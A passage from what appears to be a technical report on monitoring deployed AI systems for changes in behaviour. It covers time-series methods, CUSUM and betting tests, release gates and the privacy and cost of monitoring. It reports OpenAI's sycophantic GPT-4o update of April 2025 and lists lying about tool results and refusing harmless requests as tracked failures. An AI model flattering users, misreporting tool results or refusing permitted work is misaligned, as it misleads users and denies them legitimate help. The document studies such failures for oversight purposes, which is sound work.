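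It also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the intervention and that no other event caused a change at the same time. These are strong assumptions, and *Drug supply changes associated with a key policy on drug shortages*, a study of a Chinese health policy, states both explicitly. The study left out the first months of the Covid-19 outbreak because of the shock to drug supplies. An evaluator might similarly leave out a week with a major outage, as long as the decision doesn't depend on that week's reading.

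*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by about 11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 16% after adjustment for the seasons and for extra variation in the counts. The series had 59 monthly counts of 600 to 1,100 admissions. But hospitals were introducing a new diagnostic test in the same years, and the regression can't rule out that this affected the numbers.

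AI systems rarely produce such a long, stable series. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.1 covers 12 November to 9 December 2025, after which GPT-5.2 replaced it, so weekly figures would provide only four readings. Two readings on each side of an intervention are enough to draw a trend line for each side, but not to estimate how much the readings vary around it. Daily readings give more points, but each covers fewer cases, and results from neighbouring days tend to be correlated, which makes ordinary standard errors too small. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking for this correlation after adjusting for seasonal patterns, which for a chatbot might include school terms and weekends.

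They also advise deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a gradual change or a delayed one. An evaluator who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit will find effects that aren't there. A jump is the obvious choice for a new filter that goes to everyone at once. The effect of a change that people have to install should grow as they update.

A control series makes the design much stronger. For example, a filter that targets instructions for making weapons shouldn't change the rate of fabricated facts. If that rate falls at the same time as the rate of weapons instructions, this suggests that the grader, the traffic or the model has changed. Withdrawing the intervention is another check, because a rate that returns to its old level is hard to explain as coincidence. An operator can reasonably do this with a line about tone in a system prompt, but switching off a safeguard against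 serious harm just to confirm that it works raises the same objection as a holdout.

### When a fix follows a peak

Operators tend to act when a reading is unusually bad. Such a reading is usually due partly to bad luck or a temporary surge, so the next one will probably be better whatever they do. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes the intervention appear to have worked in a before-and-after comparison.

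Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for its size when readings follow a bell curve:

expected fall = C × σ × (1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the readings and ρ is the correlation between the first reading and the later one. C is the average number of standard deviations by which the selected readings exceed the mean, and it depends on the threshold for acting.

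Suppose weekly misbehaviour rates average 30 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 6, and the correlation between readings a month apart is 0.3. The operator applies a fix whenever the rate exceeds 40. The average reading in those weeks is 42.5, about 2.08 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the fix does nothing, the expected reading a month later is 33.7, so the operator would report a fall of 21%.

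The formula can understate the problem. Linden found that, among people who received no treatment, those with the worst initial health scores improved by 8.3 points in three months, while the formula predicted 3.4. The scores were skewed, as rates of rare misbehaviour usually are. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes health programme vendors who exploit the same effect by enrolling patients after a heart attack and counting the natural fall in their medical costs as savings.

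The best remedy is a random holdout, because regression to the mean affects both groups equally. Linden also suggests selecting cases on the average of several readings, which reduces the influence of chance. An operator who needs to act quickly can at least grade a fresh sample from the same week before applying the fix, and use it as the baseline instead of the sample that raised the alarm. This corrects for chance in the first sample, but not for a real surge that was about to subside anyway.

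Interrupted time series have the same problem. The peak just before the fix pulls the earlier trend upwards, so the projected counterfactual is too high and the fix looks more effective than it is.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. In September, Anthropic published the dates of three separate faults it had found in its servers and software.

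| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A misconfiguration corrupted the output | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler fault disturbed the choice of the next token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

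On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing accidentally sent more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected rose from 0.8% at first to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with what seemed an ordinary change.

By then Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults. A regression on its failure rate would have had to separate the effects of changes on 25, 26 and 29 August with hardly any readings between them. If two changes begin on the same day, their X terms are identical, and no amount of data from that series alone can separate their effects.

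No single cause was apparent from the complaints either, partly because the symptoms differed. Some people saw Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, while others just got worse answers. The mix of symptoms also varied by model and platform. The compiler fault was especially erratic. It could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

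The reports contradicted each other because the routing was "sticky". Someone who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. If the system had misrouted 0.8% of requests at random, a user with 50 requests would have had a one-in-three chance of at least one bad answer, and few people would have had many.

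Anthropic's tests failed to show what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

Comparing platforms might have narrowed the search much sooner. The corruption and the compiler fault did not affect Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which also offer Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A difference-in-differences comparison of Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform and on Google's could therefore have shown that the problem lay in how Anthropic's platform served the model, because a general change in the model or in users' expectations should have appeared on both.

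Comparing models could then have helped separate the three faults. According to Anthropic's dates, only misrouting affected Sonnet 4 before 25 August, only the corruption affected Opus 4.1, and only the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the comparison would have required a test sensitive enough to measure each decline.

The compiler fault also shows how the effect of one change can depend on another. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a different problem, and the workaround happened to hide the fault. The rewrite of 26 August removed it because the engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Neither the rewrite nor the older fault would have done this damage alone, so there is no single way to divide the damage between them, just as there is no single split between model and traffic.

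When an operator changes its servers or software, it can keep a few randomly chosen servers on the previous build and assign users to them at random. Such a holdout doesn't deprive anyone of a safeguard, so it raises few ethical problems. Anthropic already tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations were too noisy to reveal the faults. It has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

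After three separate changes caused similar confusion in Claude Code the following spring, Anthropic also promised "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before the operator rolls it out further. This helps show which change caused an effect only if the operator also holds back other changes, so the operator should either space changes out or randomise them separately.

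## Setting alarms and deciding what to do

At the end of a soak period, or after any weekly reading, someone has to decide whether the results are bad enough to act on. If they set the standard after seeing the numbers, they can easily explain away a real decline or overreact to a chance one. An evaluator should therefore write down beforehand which readings raise an alarm, what happens next and who can order a rollback.

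### A budget for false alarms

Suppose an evaluator checks 20 behaviours every week and raises an alarm whenever a change is significant at the 5% level. That makes 1,040 tests a year, and about 52 of them will raise an alarm even if nothing changes. With about one false alarm a week, staff will probably stop investigating alarms properly.

A better approach is to base the threshold on how many false alarms the staff can investigate. If they can investigate one a year and there are 1,040 tests a year, the threshold for each test is 1 ÷ 1,040, or about 0.1%. A reading then has to differ from the baseline by 3.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to raise an alarm. The minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 to 4.1 standard errors, so detecting a change of the same size as before takes more than twice as many questions.

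Behaviours can have unequal shares of the budget. If the five most serious ones together get half of it, the threshold is 0.19% for each of them and 0.064% for each of the other 15.

Averaging several series into one reduces the number of tests, but it can hide a problem in just one of them. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that tested each topic separately did.

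Testing more often produces more false alarms. Li retested a rolling window at the 5% level after every new observation, which Li calls the industry's default. On streams where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with the other.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A test that looks only at this week's reading can miss a small but lasting rise. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive weeks. The evaluator first converts each reading to y, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline, and then calculates

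Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the evaluator wants to detect quickly. Subtracting k every week keeps C near zero while the system is stable.

In this example, the baseline failure rate is 4%, the standard deviation of weekly readings is 1 point, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

| Week | Failure rate | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
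| 1 | 4.6% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.2% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.6% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 5.2% | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6.1% | 2.1 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8, although no single reading is three standard deviations above the baseline. C was last at zero in week 3, so the search for a cause should start around week 4. The average since then, 5.5%, is a rough estimate of the new rate and is probably too high because of regression to the mean.

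*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, compares this chart with one that raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm when both charts are set to detect rises and falls.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading chart | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
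|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often run both charts. Twenty weekly CUSUM charts with these settings would give about 2.2 false alarms a year, and raising h to about 5.8 would reduce this to one. Watching only for rises in misbehaviour would also halve the false alarms, but a sudden improvement is worth investigating because it may come from a broken grader.

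After a fix, the evaluator can restart the chart at h/2 instead of zero, in case the fix didn't work. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but only shortens the average run before a false alarm from 465 readings to 430.

These figures assume independent readings and a known baseline. Programmers may know this chart as the Page–Hinkley test. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the machine-learning literature on that test hardly discusses how much readings normally vary. Without a standard deviation from repeated null tests, an evaluator can't tell how many false alarms a given h will produce.

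*KAISEN* (2026) compared thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 runs of a monitor for unequal treatment of patients with different health insurance. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but longer delays, and at every threshold the monitor missed the change in at least one run. The average delay makes a strict threshold look better than it is because it leaves out the runs in which the monitor never raised an alarm.

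### Tests that stay valid at every look

Some tests let the evaluator check the results after every reply without increasing the risk of a false alarm. They work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a system's failure rate should be no higher than 2%, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 4%. The stake starts at 1. Each bad reply doubles it (0.04 ÷ 0.02), and each good reply multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.96 ÷ 0.98).

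If the failure rate is 2%, the stake stays the same on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks it. If 16 of 400 replies are bad, the stake is about 24, and the evaluator can reject the 2% claim at the 5% level. With only 8 bad replies, the stake would have shrunk to 0.08.

Over a long period this shrinking becomes a problem, because a bet that has lost money for a year takes a long time to recover after a real change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a solution, which is to place a new bet of 1 at every observation and add up all the stakes. If b is the factor by which the latest observation multiplies each stake, the total is

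Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × bₜ

Raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. An evaluator who grades 1,000 replies a week for each of 20 behaviours grades 1.04 million a year, so a threshold of 1.04 million limits false alarms to about one a year. If the failure rate for one behaviour doubles from 2% to 4%, detection takes roughly 1,700 replies, or less than two weeks.

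The evaluator can also change the bet between observations, as long as each bet depends only on earlier observations. Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose what might have changed in a stream of text or images, then bet on its proposals. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned what to look for detected changes faster than fixed monitors at the same false-alarm rate. This could help detect changes in behaviour that nobody has thought to track. The guarantee is only approximate when the evaluator has to estimate normal behaviour from a sample, though a sample of 30 was enough in their experiments.

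Li compared a betting test with a Page–Hinkley test on the same streams. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When Li switched to a slightly more lenient grader, the Page–Hinkley test detected the switch in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. The betting test detected it in at least 83% of runs on both. Li designed the betting test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Delay, missed harm and how often to measure

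If a system writes 10 million replies a week and a change doubles its rate of bad replies from 10 to 20 per 100,000, users receive 1,000 extra bad replies every week. If the rise in the rate equals one standard deviation of the weekly readings, the CUSUM chart takes 10.4 weeks on average to detect it, by which time users have received about 10,000 extra bad replies.

With h lowered from 5 to 4, a chart would detect the rise two weeks sooner, after about 2,000 fewer bad replies. But each chart would then give a false alarm every 168 readings on average instead of every 465, so 20 charts would give about six a year instead of two. Grading four times as many replies is often better. If sampling noise is the main source of variation, this halves the standard deviation. The same rise is then two standard deviations and takes four weeks to detect, with no extra false alarms.

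How much delay is acceptable depends on the harm. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that can be priced, such as a mistaken refund, from those that can't, such as a severe clinical error. It counts the first kind as a cost and puts a fixed limit on the probability of the second, and no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding that limit. An evaluator can set alarms the same way. For mistaken refunds, the best threshold balances the cost of a longer delay against the cost of investigating false alarms. For severe harms, the evaluator sets the limit first, and staff have to accept the false alarms that result.

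A possible schedule for a large chatbot is:

| Behaviour | Routine reading | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as encouraging suicide | Daily, plus every user report | A rate above the fixed limit, or one confirmed case of a new kind |
| Serious but more common, such as lying about tool results | Weekly | The CUSUM chart, or one reading three standard deviations above the baseline |
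| Minor, such as refusing harmless requests | Monthly | The CUSUM chart |

The operator can use past readings to check whether the interval between readings is short enough. If the operator can tolerate a rise of 2 points and the fastest gradual drift so far was 0.5 points a month, four months is the longest safe interval, and two months leaves time to respond. Switching from weekly to daily readings without grading more replies makes each reading 2.6 times as noisy. A small shift therefore takes about as long to detect, but a large, sudden one can show up within a day.

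Each change in the register that could affect behaviour should also prompt a reading, and another a few weeks later in case the effect builds up. These readings count towards the false-alarm budget. With 60 such changes a year, two readings for each and 20 behaviours, they add 2,400 tests a year, more than twice as many as the weekly schedule requires. An evaluator could save money by testing only the behaviours that a change seems likely to affect, but would miss unexpected side effects.

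### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the measured rate has probably changed, but not why. The evaluator should start with the checks that are cheap and could make the others unnecessary:

1. **Check the grader.** Have it regrade stored baseline answers. If their failure rate has changed, so has the grader.
2. **Repeat the null test.** Take two new samples from the current system. If they differ from each other more than usual, the readings have become noisier. If they agree with each other and with the alarming reading, the rise wasn't just bad luck.
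3. **Check the configuration.** Compare the hashes, returned model names, reasoning-token counts and server pools with those in the baseline records, then look for matching entries in the change register.
4. **Check the traffic mix.** Calculate the rate separately for each kind of request. Fixed probes don't need this step.
5. **Restrict, roll back or investigate further.**

The grader check is slower than the alarm, so the evaluator also has to allow time for it. After an alarm about the system, Li's monitor waits for a set number of further items, and attributes the alarm to the grader if the human-labelled reference set also raises an alarm in that time. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the monitor wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 29 of 120 runs with a wait of 50 items, and in 10 with a wait of 300. In half of those runs the system had got worse too, and Li counts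 "grader" as the right verdict for them. The system therefore needs another test once the grader is fixed, because an evaluator who stopped at that verdict would miss the real decline.

For severe harms, the operator should restrict the system first and run the other checks afterwards. If the alarm is false, users lose a feature for a day or two, but waiting could do much more harm if the alarm is real. Some incidents also have to be reported to authorities within a legal deadline.

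A rollback makes sense when the problem began with a recent change and the old version is still available. Restricting the system is better when the harm is confined to one feature or kind of request. If the rise is small and the harm reversible, the operator can leave the system running during the investigation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists other responses, including recalibration, a fallback system and human review. Xie also points out that guarantees based on the old behaviour may no longer hold after a real change, so the evaluator may need a new baseline.

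Recording how each alarm turned out helps evaluators check the standard deviation used for the charts. With a budget of one false alarm a year, four or more in a year would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so if that many occur, the standard deviation is probably too low.

### Tests before accepting an update

An operator who controls when an update arrives can test it first. For companies that build on hosted models, *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a "production contract" that states what the system must do, a set of tests that covers each risk category separately, and a "compatibility gate" that holds back the update for review if any category misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, the gate might require more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, correct formatting every time and no security violations.

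The paper tested this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable, but formatted output often broke between versions. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4, then failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance is an equally plausible explanation.

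Its thresholds were also set by intuition, but a gate needs the same statistics as any other test. If each test had 100 questions, a system with a true pass rate of 97% would fail the 95% requirement about 18% of the time. Even with a requirement of no security violations, a system that passes 30 tests could still fail one time in ten.

The share of requests whose outcome changes between versions is more informative than the two pass rates. Suppose the old version answers 940 of 1,000 requests acceptably and the new one answers 950. The total could have risen by 10 because 40 answers became acceptable and 30 became unacceptable. In that case, the outcome changed for 7% of requests, including 3% that got worse, which researchers call negative flips. The gain has a standard error of about √70, or 8.4, so it isn't statistically significant.

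Some flips happen by chance, so the evaluator should also run the old version twice. If 12 answers get worse between those two runs, about 18 of the 30 negative flips are probably due to the update. A person can read all 30 answers, and a few that give dangerous medical advice would matter more than the improvement in the total.

A failed test doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements. The company noted that another of its models scored about as low on threatening hate, and that staff who read the sexual content judged it low in severity. These may be good reasons, but outsiders can't easily judge an exception when the company hasn't published its release threshold.

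### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update of April 2025, most of the evidence favoured releasing it. The automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also ran a comparison among a small share of real users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like the new version.

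But the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The user comparison rewarded much the same thing as the training, so it was a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance but did not include their measurements in the release process.

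The contrary evidence came from the expert testers who had found the model slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users returned to it more often. Either way, OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers objected but the metrics looked good. It could have paused the release for a few days to write a hundred probes for the suspected fault.

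After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days before deciding to act. It could respond quickly because it could change the system prompt within hours and still had the earlier model to restore. However, The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user comparison looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By October 2025, it was publishing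 safety results that compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI also used the new measurements to check whether sycophancy had fallen. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of 64%. In early comparisons on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. It is encouraging that the two results agree, but OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a training signal for GPT-5. If the same kind of grader produced these results, they could overstate the improvement.

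### How medicine judges a significant change

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group, hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA), on when a change in an AI medical device matters enough to require action. The group judges drift by its speed, direction, size, cause and impact. It says companies should set a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, but gives no general numbers because the right ones depend on how doctors use the product.

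The limit on false positives may be looser for a screening system, because false positives mostly create extra work. A system that decides which patients need urgent care needs tighter limits, since even a few more missed cases could be dangerous. A sudden, large change in such a system might justify suspending it and notifying the authorities, while a slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

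Clinicians mainly need to know whether patients would receive different care. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest measuring drift by the number of patients whose treatment would change. A model can still rank patients correctly while a change in the population pushes many more of them over the threshold for treatment. A large statistical change may also make no difference to anyone's care.

Regulators also have to consider the law and fairness. Drift that has little effect on safety could still disadvantage a protected group or make the use of personal data unfair. Even unexpected improvements deserve scrutiny.

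In one of the group's examples, an AI system for breast screening recalled three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography machines. Clinicians and regulators would probably both call this significant. The AI itself had not changed, but it needed new decision thresholds for the updated machines.

The group checks first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and only then whether the definition of the disease or the labelling has. But for a chatbot with an AI grader, it makes sense to check the labelling first, because the grader can change overnight and regrading old answers takes minutes. The group's timescales are also much longer, with gradual drift taking perhaps five to ten years.

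Regulators increasingly let manufacturers agree on future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test them and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. This works well when the manufacturer decides what changes and when. A company that builds a medical product on a hosted language model can't plan for changes its provider doesn't announce, so it also needs a way to detect them and a fallback.

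## Access, privacy, cost and law

Many of the methods described so far need material that only one party has. A company that builds on a hosted model can't bring back last year's version, and an outside auditor can't sample conversations stored on someone else's servers.

### Who can measure what

| Evaluator | Can usually measure | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | All its versions on the same questions; traffic in its own products; replays and random holdouts | A view of other companies' products, and traffic it has agreed not to store |
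| Business that deploys the model | Its own conversations, complaints and results | The weights, a full list of the provider's changes, and any way to keep an old version |
| Outside auditor | Probes, simulated conversations and change detection through ordinary accounts | Real traffic, server details and full reasoning |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, under agreements with developers | Real traffic and continuous access after release |

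Developers have the most data, but they often know little about what other companies do with their models. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because these appear at cloud companies, app makers and business partners as well as at the developer. They compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly described a way to trace problems or outputs downstream, though the companies may do more than they publish.

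A business that deploys a model can see that its customers got worse advice in June, but not whether the provider changed the model. An outside auditor has much the same problem. The website LLM Weather sends the same prompts to hosted models every four hours. Its *About & Methodology* explains that the site can report a change but can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt, different routing or different hardware.

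Government institutes get access that other outsiders don't. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests successive models before release. Its results can be used to compare models at launch, but not to track a single system in use.

### Obstacles to monitoring

The broadest evidence on what gets in the way comes from the US standards institute NIST. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST ran in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

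| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | What the system does to society more widely |

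Operational and compliance monitoring received relatively little attention in the papers and workshops. Yet operational problems can change a model's answers for weeks, as Anthropic's server faults did in 2025.

Attendees complained that monitoring had no trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure. Ziosi and colleagues add that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. Without a common method, two companies can each report that they monitor sycophancy but publish rates that nobody can compare.

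A developer doesn't know how people use its model in another company's product unless that company monitors the use and shares what it learns. Businesses can also miss some of their own employees' AI use if those employees use personal accounts. Some attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Incentives are also weak. One attendee observed that nobody will pay for monitoring until customers want it, and others noted that companies have little reason to report incidents. Even organisations willing to do the monitoring struggle to hire people who can do it, and one attendee warned that those without enough experts risk blind spots and overconfidence. Another described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the full rules on human-subjects research.

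Attendees did not agree on how often to measure. They asked whether to measure at fixed intervals or after particular events, and one wondered, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Long-term tracking takes extra logging and patience, and attendees noted that outside evaluations are often done only once. A single programme can settle the question by combining regular measurements with extra ones after each change, as in the previous section, but this schedule isn't an accepted standard.

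These findings identify the obstacles practitioners raised but don't measure how common or serious each one is. NIST worked from workshop notes and found many of the papers by following citations from a few starting points. The review included papers only up to June 2025, before most of the calibration and replay studies came out. Some methods attendees asked for, such as ways to set a baseline and a threshold for action, now exist in at least an early form.

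### Consent and retention

To sample real traffic, an operator has to process what people wrote in private. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators obtain users' informed consent or anonymise the data rigorously. They also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

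Good records include the exact time of each reply, but that can help someone work out who a user is. As a compromise, the operator can keep the exact time in a protected record and give outsiders only the date.

Deletion rules limit how far back an evaluator can go. An operator that deletes conversations after 30 days can still grade a sample every month, but if the grader changes a year later, nobody can regrade the old replies. To compare the old and new graders on the same conversations, the operator has to run both before those conversations are deleted. The operator could also ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for several years. Volunteers may not be typical, so their conversations are better for checking graders than for estimating overall rates. The answers to probes contain no personal data, so they can provide a continuous record.

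Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the replies. If the contract allows it, the provider can grade each reply before deleting it and keep only the score. The provider can then calculate how often the graded behaviour occurs, but no one can check the scores afterwards because the replies have been deleted.

### How excluded traffic biases a trend

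If some traffic is excluded from the sample, the measured rate of bad replies can change when the excluded share changes. Suppose consumers receive 60% of a system's replies, with 40 bad ones per 100,000, and business users receive the other 40%, with 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is 28 per 100,000. Half of the business traffic then moves to zero retention and can no longer be sampled. Consumer replies now make up three quarters of the sample, and the measured rate rises 16%, to 32.5, although the rate in each group is the same as before.

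The system can also appear to improve if people switch off logging before they discuss something sensitive, because the riskiest conversations are then missing from the sample.

A provider usually still knows how many requests each customer sends, because it charges for them. It can calculate separate rates for consumers and businesses and weight them by their true shares of the traffic, which brings the estimate back to 28. This works only if the businesses that demand zero retention resemble those that don't. They may differ, because a hospital may be more likely than a furniture shop to demand zero retention, and its staff ask riskier questions.

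When the evaluator can't defend that assumption, it is more honest to report a range. In the example, 20% of all traffic is missing. If the rate in the missing traffic could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per 100,000, the overall rate is between 26 and 46 per 100,000, so a rise from 28 to 35 could easily go unnoticed. Evaluators should publish each rate with the share of traffic it covers. The change register should also include new privacy settings and large customers who move to zero retention.

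### What aggregate analysis hides

Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study conversations without reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to protect individuals. An evaluator could use such a tool to track changes in the mix of requests, such as a doubling in requests for personal advice.

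Clio's developers acknowledge several limits, which Rao and colleagues quote. Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended, its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and it can't directly observe AI's effects on society. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail.

That trade-off matters most for rare misbehaviour. A rate of 3 per 100,000 would produce 30 cases in a million conversations. If these are spread evenly over ten subjects, each has about three. A tool that hides any group of fewer than 50 conversations would show none of them.

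Groups of conversations are also hard to compare over time. If the software forms new groups for each period, one group in March may correspond to parts of three groups in June. A fixed list of categories makes the periods comparable, while a separate search for new groups can still reveal unexpected uses. Evaluators also need to record the version of the summarising model, because replacing it can change the groups even if the conversations stay the same.

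### What a year of monitoring costs

Daily-Bench ran HELM Lite, a general benchmark, on five commercial endpoints, according to Chauvin and colleagues. It stopped after 40 days because of its cost. If it ran once a day, as its name suggests, the same number of runs would have lasted more than three years at one a month.

The cost of an AI grader depends on how much it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

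cost = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written × judgements per score

Averaging five judgements for each score multiplies only the second part by five. The first part grows quickly when a grader needs the earlier conversation as context. In a conversation with 20 user messages and 20 replies of equal length, a grader that reads each reply and everything before it to score that reply reads 420 messages, 10.5 times as many as the conversation contains.

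The following budget covers one system and five batteries of 77 questions. Each battery is large enough to detect a five-point change. The evaluator takes a reading every month and three more after alarms. Each month, the evaluator also grades enough traffic to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 bad replies per 100,000.

| Item | Amount in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change detection | Hourly checks of one endpoint | $2 |
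| Answers to probes | 69,300 | $2,100 |
| AI grading of those answers | 69,300 | $110 |
| Coding tasks for agents | 50 a week | $6,500 |
| AI grading of sampled traffic | 2.82 million replies | $4,400 |
| People checking flagged replies | 28,500 replies, or 950 hours | $47,500 |
| Two full-time staff | – | $400,000 |
| Total | – | $460,600 |

The machine costs are based on prices from 2025 and 2026. Chauvin and colleagues paid an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens on the cheap endpoints they monitored. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* puts the price difference between cheap and expensive models at roughly tenfold, so the budget multiplies those prices by ten, to $3.80 and $12.

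Each probe uses 1,600 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The average question in *LiveBench* (2024), a general benchmark, took 1,612 input tokens and 395 output tokens; the output figure here is higher to allow for reasoning. AI grading costs $0.00156 per answer, which is Li's price for a strong grader. The price for the coding tasks comes from a developer who tracks Claude's performance. On Hacker News, the developer estimated that 50 tasks a day with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $100–150 in API fees, which comes to $36,500–$54,750 a year. The developer also found the daily results too noisy to be very useful.

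The staff costs assume $200,000 a year for each full-time employee, and two minutes at $50 an hour for each flagged reply. On these figures, staff account for 97% of the total cost, and would still account for 77% if every machine cost were ten times higher. An outside auditor with no traffic to grade would save about $52,000 but would still need most of the staff time for writing questions, checking graders and investigating alarms. Cheaper tokens will therefore do little to solve the staffing problem that NIST's workshops identified.

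### When a provider retires a model

Retiring a model ends its series and rules out many later comparisons. The evaluator can no longer repeat a null test on the old model or keep some users on it as a holdout. The evaluator also can't run the old model on conversations that take place after its retirement, which is one of the four combinations in the crossed comparison of old and new models on old and new conversations.

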